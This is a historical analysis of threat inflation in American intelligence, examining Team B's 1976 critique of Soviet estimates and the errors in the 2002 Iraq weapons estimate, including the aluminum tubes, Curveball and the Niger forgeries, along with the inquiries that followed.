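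This argument depends on official doctrine being a good guide to what leaders intend. The panel trusted doctrine because it believed that a Communist government instructs its officials through public pronouncements, so its leaders cannot tell their own people things very different from what they mean. When Soviet officials were more reassuring in private with Westerners, the panel assumed that they were trying to influence foreign opinion. By this rule, threatening statements are evidence but reassuring ones are not. Khrushchev's false boast in 1959 about mass-producing ICBMs is a reason to doubt the rule.

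The panel explained Soviet behavior in a similar way. It acknowledged that the Soviets had generally been cautious and preferred to retreat from confrontations with the United States, but it attributed this to military weakness and expected the caution to fade as they grew stronger. By that logic, both bold and cautious acts are evidence of aggressive aims, which comes close to the circular reasoning that Kaufmann describes. Team B did at least predict that a stronger Soviet Union would take more risks. Its defenders could later cite the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan, although attacking a poor neighbor was far from the direct challenge to the West that the panel had described.

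### A weapon nobody had found

The panel's handling of submarines shows how it treated missing evidence. American missile submarines could retaliate after any attack because the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean. In 1975 the intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviets had "little potential" for learning to find them within ten years. Navies normally find submarines by sound, but the Soviets were also researching other methods, such as detecting the magnetic disturbance a submarine makes. American intelligence knew that this research was extensive but had not seen it produce a working system.

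Team B found the absence of deployed non-acoustic systems "difficult to understand," given how much the Soviets were spending. It suggested that they might "have, in fact, deployed some operational non-acoustic systems" and would deploy more in the next few years. The panel raised the possibility that the systems were hidden, but not that the program had failed. Thomas Lanphier had reasoned the same way about Soviet missile tests in 1958.

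Team B had a reasonable criticism here. The official forecast was unusually firm for one that looked ten years ahead, and the agencies admitted they knew little about the direction of Soviet research. Team B was justified in saying that the chance of a Soviet success was not zero. It also asked for a thorough review by scientists of "indisputable neutrality," a standard the selection of its own members did not meet.

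Intelligence analysts disagreed about whether a Soviet bomber, which Americans called the Backfire, could reach the United States. Most put the distance it could fly out and back without refueling at about 2,800 nautical miles, while a recent CIA study said 1,850 to 2,100. The panel gave a fair account of the evidence that the Soviets meant the plane for targets in Europe and China: they had few tanker aircraft, their crews rarely practiced refueling, and most of the flights were short. It replied that every Backfire seen so far had equipment for refueling in the air, and that the United States planned to send its own FB-111 bombers against the Soviet Union although they had a shorter range.

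Those were good arguments about what the plane could do. The panel's argument about its purpose relied on how many the Soviets would build. They had just over 20 Backfires in 1976, and the panel expected them to have built perhaps 500 by early 1984. It reasoned that these, together with a smaller new bomber already in production, would be more than the Soviets needed for Europe and China, so some of the planes must have another purpose. But the panel was inferring Soviet intentions from a forecast, since most of those planes had not yet been built.

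### The missiles in Soviet records

Team B challenged the official numbers most directly on the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The United States kept its 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, underground concrete shafts that only a very close hit could destroy. If Soviet missiles were accurate enough, a surprise attack could wipe out most of the Minutemen. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of the circle around a target within which half the warheads will fall, so a smaller figure means a more accurate missile.

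Speaking for the accuracy panel at a joint meeting on September 9, 1976, Roland Herbst said the group believed Soviet guidance instruments were better than the official estimate allowed. According to the CIA minutes, he also said that no data existed on the guidance systems of the SS-18 and SS-19, two of the main new Soviet missiles. The group relied partly on indirect signs, such as the Soviet practice of testing missiles from working silos.

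*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) gave the actual figures much later, using the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defense industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. When the Soviets began deploying missiles with several separately aimed warheads in 1974, American analysts estimated their accuracy at about 470 meters. After the panel's challenge, they generally assumed about 400 meters. Kataev's papers give 650 to 700 meters. The original estimate, which the panel said understated Soviet accuracy, had already overstated it, and the revision increased the error.

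Podvig compares Soviet records with the official American estimates, so his figures do not test whatever exact number Herbst's group had in mind, but they show that the group pushed the estimate in the wrong direction. American analysts also overestimated the accuracy of the improved missiles that the Soviets began testing in 1977, rating them at 220 to 280 meters. Soviet tests gave 350 to 430 meters, over a shorter distance than a real attack on the United States would have covered.

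The table compares the main American forecasts with the Soviet figures that Podvig reports. Only the forecast about the SS-16 comes from the objectives panel. The others are official estimates, most from after 1976.

| Subject | American forecast or estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first missiles with separately aimed warheads | 470 m before Team B, about 400 m after | 650–700 m |
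| Accuracy, improved versions deployed from 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
| SS-16 mobile ICBM | program will "continue apace" (Team B) | never deployed |
| ICBM warheads in 1988 | about 10,000 (1981–82 estimate) | 6,200–6,500 planned |
| Strength of missile silos | 5,000 psi, in some estimates 15,000–25,000 | 1,500 psi at most |
| Share of Minuteman silos destroyed by two warheads each | 75–80% (1981 estimate) | barely reached that level in 1991 |

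Team B worried that the Soviets could add a third stage to a shorter-range missile, the SS-20, and so turn a force aimed at Europe into one that could reach America. Nobody in American intelligence disputed that this was possible. But Team B also predicted that the Soviets would keep improving the SS-16, a missile that could be moved by truck. In fact, the Soviets were dissatisfied with the SS-16 and agreed to give it up in the arms talks of the late 1970s.

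Warhead numbers also weaken the claim that the agencies consistently underestimated Soviet programs. In 1974, official forecasts for the mid-1980s ranged from about 7,000 to 14,000 ICBM warheads. Even the low figure was more than the Soviets planned.

### Were the Soviets preparing to win?

Team B overestimated the missiles but could still have been right about Soviet aims, because Soviet leaders might have wanted a war-winning force and failed to build one. Podvig argues against this using evidence of what they ordered. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet officials argued so bitterly over strategy that the dispute became known as the "small civil war." They could keep the existing missiles, which sat in weak silos and would be useful mainly for striking first, or build missiles that could survive an attack. They chose the second option and decided to put missiles with several warheads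 in stronger silos, so that more warheads would be left to retaliate.

Later programs had the same priority. The Soviets spent heavily on protecting missile electronics from radiation, on mobile missiles, and on radars and command systems that would let them launch under attack. They considered a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy in the late 1970s, but did not deploy it. After the Cold War, senior Soviet officers told interviewers that the Soviet Union had not sought a first-strike force. Podvig treats their testimony as needing support from documents, which is sensible, since retired officers have reason to describe their work as defensive.

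Some of the evidence Team B cited for its view supports Podvig's at least as well. Strong command posts would help a country fight a long nuclear war, but they would also help it retaliate after being hit. Team B considered only the first explanation and called the command-post program clear evidence that the Soviets wanted a war-fighting capability. The historian Raymond Garthoff criticized this general approach to inferring Soviet intentions as early as 1978.

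Podvig thinks that the Soviets wanted at least parity and may have sought advantage, but that their buildup came mainly from the inertia of a huge arms industry that nobody could restrain. For example, they chose three new missile types at once, largely to satisfy competing design bureaus. Team B looked for a grand strategy behind every program, so it was unlikely to notice waste and bureaucratic rivalry, which American analysts knew well from their own armed services.

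### What the critics conceded

The intelligence community's staff reviewed Team B's report in a draft memorandum, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (February 1977). They checked estimates from 1960 onward and found the charge of mirror-imaging "sustained." Analysts had expected the Soviets to be content with parity, although Soviet military writings of the time, read properly, showed that the military had dropped the idea of assured destruction in the mid-1960s. The reviewers also accepted that analysts rarely looked at Soviet programs as a whole. On antisubmarine research, however, they found that the agencies had understood the Soviet approach and had reached a different conclusion by analysis.

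The reviewers rejected the suggestion that analysts had played down Soviet strength to protect détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. They also wrote that the panel's alternative view of Soviet aims was "asserted, not documented." Since the reviewers worked for the people the panel had criticized, their concessions are stronger evidence than their denials.

The panel was also right that American intelligence had badly underestimated Soviet military spending. A source who had seen the 1970 Soviet military budget gave a figure twice the American estimate, and the agencies had already revised their numbers. But Team B claimed that economic limits had not affected Soviet strategic forces and probably would not. Podvig found that the cost of rebuilding silos was apparently the main limit on how many new missiles the Soviets deployed.

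In 1978 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said that an outside review was a legitimate idea and that Team B had made valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. It also faulted the official estimate for treating Soviet objectives too briefly to be useful. But it declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. Wallop objected that nobody can assess the quality of two estimates without asking which is more accurate. He had a point, but the committee had no way to settle that question in 1978.

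Pipes (1986) defended the panel in *Team B*, ten years after the exercise. He blamed American scientists for persuading the government that nuclear weapons had no use except deterrence, and for believing Soviet scientists who privately agreed with them. He wrote that Soviet military journals were strictly censored and so reflected the government's views, and that their contributors discussed how to win. He added that the new Soviet missiles had such large payloads and were so accurate that their only purpose could be to destroy America's nuclear forces in a war.

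His argument about the journals is his best, and the 1977 reviewers largely agreed with it. Soviet figures show that his argument about accuracy was wrong. American analysts had lowered their estimate of the SS-19's accuracy in 1985, from a typical miss of about 220 meters to about 390.

In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that works on nuclear strategy, reprinted excerpts from the report in its journal and wrote that some of the same analytical mistakes persist. That is a fair reason to read Team B again, because anyone studying a foreign government risks mirror-imaging, or assuming that it thinks like their own. But the editors kept the general critique and left out the chapters on particular weapons, where most of the checkable claims are. They also cut the panel's sentence about how its members had been chosen and kept the next one, about its effort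 to be objective.

### Competition, or one side of it

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that choosing one kind of expert for the objectives panel had made the outcome "predetermined," and it recommended that future outside reviews draw on a broad range of views. The agencies had made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to argue with famous and articulate opponents. Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for an effort to force a bleaker estimate. He pointed out that the agencies could already dissent from an NIE.

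Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat, thought Team B was supposed to consist of critics. If the aim is to find out why official analysts keep making a certain mistake, he argued, it is reasonable to ask people who disagree with them. A similar exercise in 1962 might have used experts who had doubted the missile gap. Wallop added that dissents in the estimates had long been confined to small footnotes, which few busy officials would notice.

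Moynihan's defense works for a critique, but Team B also offered its own account of Soviet aims. A lawyer's brief is useful in court because the other side files one too and a judge weighs both. The official analysts were writing a general estimate rather than a reply to Team B, and nobody had the job of judging between the two. Team B even recommended that outside teams like itself report directly to the president about every two years, with no one allowed to review or revise their work first.

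A balanced panel would not have solved every problem. The committee praised the technical panels for their constructive exchanges with the agencies, but the accuracy estimate got worse after one of them challenged it. Neither side had data on the guidance systems, so a debate could change the analysts' minds without bringing them closer to the right answer.

Team B also wanted to persuade people outside the government. According to CIA minutes, Pipes told the panel on December 2, 1976, that he would press for as large an audience as possible, and he raised the possibility of unclassified articles. Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would distort the report and discredit it. On December 26 the *New York Times* published an account, and the Senate committee never learned who had leaked the material. In July 1977, Pipes published an article in *Commentary* on why the Soviet Union thought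 it could win a nuclear war.

Team B's members seem to have believed what they wrote, and they argued much the same thing in secret and in public. They were probably not lying, but they could still have inflated the threat, because they had agreed to write a lawyer's brief instead of a disinterested analysis. The intelligence agencies soon wrote that the Soviets aimed to "fight, survive, and win" a nuclear war, but this is weak independent support for Team B because Podvig credits the panel with influencing that judgment. The stronger evidence against the panel is the staff review of February 1977, which found, even without Soviet archives, that the panel had not documented its case.

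## How did the 2002 estimates of Iraq's weapons go wrong?

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most believed it was also rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, a team the United States and its allies sent to look for the weapons, found no significant stockpiles and no nuclear program.

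The agencies began with a reasonable suspicion, because Saddam Hussein had hidden such weapons before, but they came to treat it as fact. They accepted weak evidence that fit it, explained away evidence that did not, and gave their readers little idea of how weak the case was. Team B had complained in 1976 that analysts studied Soviet weapons without asking what the Soviets wanted them for. The 2002 analysts misread Hussein's purchases because they were so sure of his intentions.

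Senior officials then made claims that went beyond the estimate, especially about ties between Iraq and al-Qaeda, the group that carried out the September 11 attacks. Scholars still disagree about whether political pressure made the estimate itself more alarming.

### What the estimate judged

Intelligence agencies wrote the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) in a hurry. Several members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for it that September, when the country was already debating war, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's 2004 report. The agencies had never written an NIE devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and had last assessed them jointly in December 2000.

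The table compares the estimate's declassified *Key Judgments* (2002) with what the Iraq Survey Group found. The findings come from the *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the WMD Commission's 2005 report. President Bush appointed the commission, and Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, led it.

| Subject | October 2002 estimate | Confidence | Iraq Survey Group |
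|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Iraq has them, has resumed production and probably holds 100–500 metric tons | high that Iraq has them | no substantial stockpiles, no credible sign of production after 1991 |
| Biological weapons | Iraq has them and can make more in mobile factories | high that Iraq has them | Iraq destroyed its weapons and probably its bulk agent in 1991–92; no mobile factories |
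| Nuclear weapons | Iraq has none, but is rebuilding its program and will probably have one by 2007–2009 | moderate | no attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| Missiles | some exceed the United Nations range limit of 150 km | high | the estimate was right |

In the estimate, the agencies were much less sure about what Hussein would do with his weapons. They judged that for now he seemed to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States, for fear of giving Washington a stronger reason for war, but that he might help al-Qaeda carry out a chemical or biological attack if he were desperate. They had low confidence in their judgments about when he would use such weapons, whether he would secretly attack American territory, and whether he would share weapons with al-Qaeda. The case for war depended on these judgments about his intentions as well as on the agencies' more confident ones about Iraq's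 capability.

Some of the confident judgments rested on very little evidence. The agencies admitted that they had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile, then estimated its size in the same sentence. The 2002 estimate did include dissents. The Air Force's intelligence chief, for example, doubted that Iraq was building small drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents, because their size suggested they were for reconnaissance.

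### Why analysts expected to find weapons

Analysts had twice underestimated Iraq's weapons programs and did not want to miss another threat. In November 1990 they thought Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no organized program. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone expected. Before the war they also thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agent. In 1995, after Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted to making 30,165 liters.

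The agencies stayed fairly careful for the rest of the 1990s. After United Nations inspectors left Iraq in 1998, analysts worried about what the country could do without them. But in December 2000 the agencies still wrote that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps toward rebuilding its nuclear program.

The WMD Commission criticized analysts because their suspicion that Iraq still had hidden weapons "hardened into a presumption." They began to require evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons, which no amount of searching could fully provide. The commission did not blame them for the suspicion itself. In *War in Iraq* (2004), the British war historian Lawrence Freedman similarly writes that people who assumed Iraq had more weapons than it declared were rarely proved wrong while the inspectors were there.

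### Aluminum tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a strong aluminum alloy. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium that a bomb needs. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were for an 81-millimeter artillery rocket called the Nasser 81.

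All the agencies agreed that Iraq could turn the tubes into centrifuges, but Energy did not think it was likely to do so. Its Oak Ridge laboratory calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to make one bomb a year. A design that Iraq had built with German help before the Gulf War was four to five times as productive. Iraq was also seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, and Energy pointed out that no country trying to acquire the bomb had ever run that many.

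The CIA's argument depended partly on the tubes being unsuitable for rockets. It relied on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, which judged that Iraq was highly unlikely to want them for rockets. The center was mistaken. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in Iraq's existing Nasser rockets, and Iraq had declared the alloy to inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department had published the measurements in August 2001, but the center's two rocket analysts said they had not received its reports.

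A CIA officer suggested comparing the tubes with the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket from which Iraq had copied its own. In early September 2002 the CIA rejected the suggestion, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

Analysts also read contrary evidence as support for their view. When Iraq said the aluminum tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a "cover story." The estimate treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign that the purchase was a high priority, although an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a tube made to looser standards.

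Iraq did behave oddly. It asked for more precise tubes than its rockets seemed to need, and shortly before the war it was accepting lower-quality local tubes while still trying to import the precise ones. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this mostly to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. An analyst in 2002 could reasonably have been suspicious. But whether the tubes fit a known rocket was a technical question the agencies could have answered at the time, so this mistake is harder to excuse than a wrong guess about Hussein's plans.

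The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) agreed with the Energy Department about the tubes. It believed Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons, but it wrote that the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" that he was pursuing a coherent program. It refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb because it did not see the work happening.

The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It relied on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, its efforts to keep nuclear scientists together, activity at suspect sites, and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. The commission found this evidence too thin to support the conclusion, and some of it was wrong. For instance, the estimate said that many workers at a planned magnet factory came from Iraq's old centrifuge program, but they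 had worked on a different method of enriching uranium.

### Curveball

The judgment that Iraq had biological weapons depended mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom American intelligence called Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq made biological agents in mobile factories. The service passed on what he said but would not let Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him.

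American assessments became firmer as his reports accumulated. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three. In September 2002 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told senators that "we know" Iraq could make biological agents in mobile units.

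Nobody had properly checked the source. The Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence service saw itself as a "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether to believe him. The analysts found his story detailed and technically sound, which suggested that someone could have built the factories he described but was weak evidence that Iraq had.

There were several warnings about Curveball. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of people it would normally consider fabricators, but that it was inclined to believe much of what he said. Satellite pictures of the site he described showed a wall across the path that he said the trucks used. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis might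 have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

The estimate attributed its claim about mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources." Apart from Curveball, there were three, and each had supplied a single report. One had come through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Hussein overthrown, and was already known to be a fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so it went into the estimate.

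In late September or early October 2002, a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the service handling Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative said Curveball was "crazy" and might be making things up, but that his service would deny this publicly. The division chief passed the warning on without much urgency because he assumed there were other sources. On December 19, one of his officers argued at a CIA meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst defended Curveball and prevailed.

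Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in his speech to the United Nations Security Council on February 5, 2003. Powell had spent days at the CIA trying to remove doubtful material, but nobody told him about the doubts over Curveball. The division chief says he warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, shortly before the speech. McLaughlin told the commission that he remembered no such conversation and would never have allowed the material through if he had been warned. Two colleagues recalled the division chief telling them about the warning afterward. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

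### Uranium from Niger

The third piece of evidence came from a foreign intelligence service, which reported in late 2001 and early 2002 that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of natural uranium. After Vice President Cheney asked about it, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger in February 2002. A former prime minister of Niger told Wilson he knew of no such contract, but said that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations," which he took to mean uranium. Wilson's report could therefore be used to support or dispute the claim that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger.

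The estimate mentioned the alleged uranium deal but said that the agencies could not confirm it, and left it out of the key judgments. In an annex, INR called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious." Iraq already had about 500 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium under international inspection, so even a real purchase would have been better evidence of Hussein's intentions than of how soon he could build a bomb.

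On October 9, 2002, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents that supposedly recorded a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, soon told other agencies that it doubted they were genuine. The CIA's weapons analysts did not get copies for months and went on citing the deal without mentioning the doubts. In his State of the Union address on January 28, 2003, President Bush said that the British government had learned of Iraq's search for African uranium, a line that no intelligence agency had asked him to remove.

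The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectors, saw that the documents were forgeries as soon as it received them. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000," which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew the reports in April 2003, after the invasion. The Iraq Survey Group later found only one offer of uranium to Iraq after 1991. It came from a Ugandan businessman, and Iraq had apparently turned him down.

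### What the inquiries concluded

*Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee found that key judgments in the 2002 estimate "either overstated, or were not supported by," the evidence behind them. The committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on interviews with more than 200 people. To avoid judging by hindsight, its staff tried to set aside postwar discoveries until they had compared the estimate with that evidence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*, the committee also said that CIA analysts had suffered from groupthink and could not consider that Iraq might have dismantled its weapons programs.

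The White House refused to give the committee the president's daily intelligence briefs. The WMD Commission did see the ones about Iraq's weapons, and thought they had many of the same faults in a worse form. Their headlines left no room for doubt, and frequent articles on one subject gave the impression that evidence was mounting, even when they all relied on a single source. The WMD Commission (2005) wrote to Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

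One defender of the estimate, quoted by ProCon, a website that collects opposing arguments, said after reexamining every line that the drafters had been "on solid ground." That is a fair defense of the general suspicion of Iraq, but the claim of "high confidence" in biological weapons is harder to defend because the agencies had never interviewed their main source.

### Where officials went further than the agencies

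The first two inquiries looked at the intelligence agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008) compared what officials had said with what the agencies had told them. It focused on five speeches, three by Bush and one each by Cheney and Powell. It counted a statement as substantiated if it matched the intelligence of the time, even if that intelligence was wrong.

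According to *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* (Crail, 2008), the committee found that the intelligence supported many of the administration's general statements about Iraq's weapons, including the claim that Iraq had them. But officials sounded more certain about weapons production and drones than the intelligence agencies were.

The committee's chairman, John Rockefeller, a Democrat from West Virginia, listed the areas where officials had gone beyond the intelligence. According to Rockefeller (2008), in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, these included:

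- Bush's and Powell's suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, or that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda to use weapons
- Bush's and Cheney's statements that Hussein was prepared to give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists for attacks on the United States
- Cheney's repeated claim that the lead September 11 hijacker had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague
- Defense Secretary Rumsfeld's claim that Iraq had weapons facilities too deep underground for conventional airstrikes to destroy
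- Bush's and Cheney's statements about what Iraq would be like after the war, which left out the agencies' concerns
- statements about Iraqi chemical weapons production, made before the October estimate, that left out the agencies' uncertainty

The committee said that the available intelligence contradicted only one of these, the claim that Hussein was ready to arm terrorists. A November 2002 NIE had "dismissed the claim" of a partnership with al-Qaeda, according to a Senate speech by Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic member of the committee, reprinted in emptywheel's *Whitehouse* (2008). Bush therefore had better information on terrorism that he could have used in his State of the Union address two months later.

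The committee approved the report by 10 votes to 5. Four Republicans objected that the majority had refused to review similar statements by the Clinton administration and had given the officials no chance to respond. The first objection does little to defend the claims about al-Qaeda, because a claim can go beyond the intelligence even if others have made it too. The second matters more for judging the officials' motives, on which the committee made no finding. A senior aide told the Los Angeles Times (*Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*) that it was "inherently problematic" to try to establish what policymakers knew at the time.

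Of the claims made in the Iraq debate, those about al-Qaeda best fit the definition of threat inflation, because officials were trying to alarm the public and disinterested analysts with the same evidence had already rejected what they said. Powell's claim about mobile factories was just as false, but he had asked the CIA to check it. The weapons claims are harder to classify because officials could point to an estimate that supported them. That would be a poor excuse if officials had pushed the agencies into writing the estimate.

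### Did political pressure change the estimate?

The WMD Commission blamed thin intelligence and poor analysis for the errors in the assessments of Iraq's weapons. It found "no evidence of political pressure" on the assessments, and every analyst it asked denied changing a judgment for political reasons.

Paul Pillar, who oversaw the agencies' analysis of the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that this method could catch only the crudest kind of pressure. Analysts are rarely ordered to change a conclusion, and few would admit to obeying such an order. In his account, everyone knew that the administration was heading for war and which findings it would welcome, and this influenced analysts, perhaps without their noticing. He also argued that the administration had decided on war first and then used intelligence to win support for it, so the estimate was not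 why it went to war.

The commission's own evidence includes something close to what Pillar describes. The Energy Department's analyst denied that anyone had pressured the department to agree that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. But the analyst conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't. A former senior intelligence officer said the department's position had made sense politically but not substantively.

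In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner explained why leaders would want such help. Leaders who have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy need to persuade doubters, and intelligence is persuasive because it seems to come from impartial experts with secret knowledge. Leaders therefore have a reason to press the agencies to support the policy. In Rovner's view, the Bush administration's pressure helped turn uncertain assessments of Iraq into firm ones during 2002. *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, notes that some critics made the opposite charge about Iran, that the agencies wrote their later estimates of its nuclear program to constrain the White House.

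The timing of the estimate supports Rovner up to a point. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, found a July 2002 draft of the public paper on Iraq's weapons. That paper was supposed to summarize the NIE, which Congress did not request until September. The final paper also made the agencies look more confident and united than they were, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank. In a separate article, *Intelligence Failures* (2004), Carnegie wrote that the change from earlier assessments to the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers had influenced the agencies.

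But the main errors began before the campaign for war. Analysts started raising their estimates of Iraq's biological weapons in 2000, under Bill Clinton, and the CIA decided in 2001 that the tubes were for centrifuges. Pressure in 2002 cannot explain why analysts first reached these conclusions. It could help explain why they did not re-examine them when the stakes rose, although the CIA's refusal to check the Italian rocket also looks like ordinary overconfidence.

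Pressure is a more plausible explanation for the failure to reassess the estimate after October. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 760 inspections at about 500 sites by the end of February. Crail reports that they told the Security Council that month that they had found no evidence of active weapons programs. According to Crail's sources, neither the intelligence agencies nor the administration reassessed the October estimate after this. In 1961, by contrast, American agencies cut their forecast of Soviet missiles within months of getting good satellite pictures. Analysts in 2003 had less time and weaker evidence, since inspectors can miss things that a camera would not. But they still had good reason to review the estimate, and the administration had little interest in asking them to do so when it was about to invade.

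Robert Jervis, who studied the case after the war, thought politics explained less of the error than critics believed. He agreed that the analysis was poor, but argued that better analysis would have lowered the agencies' confidence without reversing their conclusion, because Hussein's record made suspicion so plausible. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

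Jervis is probably right about chemical and biological weapons. Without Curveball, the agencies would likely have returned to their earlier view that Iraq could have biological weapons, and nobody had proof that Iraq had destroyed them. His argument is less convincing on the nuclear program. The tubes were the main evidence that Iraq had restarted it, and the WMD Commission found that the rest of the evidence was not persuasive. If analysts had identified the tubes correctly, the majority might well have ended up close to INR's position, or to what all the agencies had written in December 2000.

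The agreement among foreign services is also weaker support than it seems. The British judged that the tubes would suit a centrifuge with some changes, but said no definitive intelligence tied them to a nuclear program. Britain's government was making its own case for war, so its published claims were hardly an independent check. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Brian Jones, the chief weapons specialist on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, later wrote that officials had repeatedly deflected his doubts about the stronger claims.

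The clearest evidence of pressure on analysts concerns al-Qaeda, and there the pressure mostly failed. Rockefeller said that administration officials pressed analysts to support a link between Iraq and the September 11 attacks. When the CIA would not, a Pentagon policy office prepared its own analysis and gave it to senior officials. The Defense Department's inspector general later called this inappropriate but not illegal. The analysts' refusal is a good argument that the White House could not dictate an estimate, but they had examined the al-Qaeda claims and did not believe them. They already believed that Iraq had hidden weapons, so on that subject officials only had to avoid encouraging second thoughts.

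Historians have more recently shifted their attention from the agencies to the president. In *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), Melvyn Leffler argues that Bush was not set on war from the start. He says Bush feared another attack after September 11, was too confident in American power, and hoped for a time that the threat of force would make Hussein give way. Leffler relies partly on interviews with former officials, who have an interest in being remembered as frightened rather than dishonest, but he also uses documents. If he is right, Bush probably believed most of what he said about Iraq's weapons, and the intelligence agencies gave him reason to, though they gave him much less reason to say that Hussein was ready to arm terrorists.

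## Why do officials exaggerate threats, and why did public debate not correct the Iraq claims?

Not all historians of the Iraq War share Leffler's view that Bush was frightened. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into a security school, whose members think Bush invaded mainly to protect the country from Iraq's supposed weapons and terrorist ties, and a hegemony school, whose members think he wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Officials exaggerated because they were afraid if the security school is right, or because they needed to frighten others if the hegemony school is.

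Either way, their claims had to get past Congress, the press and independent experts. The "marketplace of ideas" theory holds that open debate in a democracy exposes false claims about foreign policy, because the people a bad policy would hurt have reason to check the arguments for it. Debate failed to do this in 2002, and scholars blame the power of the presidency, the shock of September 11, or an older habit of treating doubt as disloyalty. The first two explain a good deal about Iraq, but during the missile gap the people raising the alarm had the advantage even though the president was trying to calm the country.

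### Where exaggeration begins

Thrall and Cramer sort explanations of threat inflation into four groups by cause. Realists attribute it to uncertainty about other governments, psychologists to errors of reasoning, constructivists to a nation's idea of itself, and scholars of domestic politics to what officials stand to gain.

Realists expect leaders to prepare for the worst and sometimes to "spin" the danger so that the public prepares too. Many realists find this excusable and doubt it can be cured. If they are right, estimates should be highest when evidence is scarce or an enemy has just attacked by surprise, and should fall as evidence improves. The agencies' missile estimates did fall in 1961, after satellites had photographed the bases. The realist case looks weaker when officials keep making a claim after getting better information, as Bush did with Iraq and al-Qaeda. It also has difficulty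 explaining why, in August 1960, the Air Force forecast more than three times as many Soviet launchers as the Army and Navy did. The evidence was uncertain enough to allow either number, but uncertainty alone cannot explain why each service chose the one it did.

Besides motivated biases, psychologists study unmotivated ones, mental shortcuts that everyone uses. The best known is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and our own by our circumstances. A government that buys missiles in response to a rival may therefore take the rival's missiles as proof of aggression. Team B interpreted Soviet command posts this way. People also tend to keep a belief once they have formed it. If these biases cause threat inflation, officials should say the same things in private as in public, and people with nothing to gain should make the same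 mistakes. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the Iraq War also believed that Iraq had banned weapons, which is good evidence for this explanation. Proof that officials doubted their own claims would be evidence against it.

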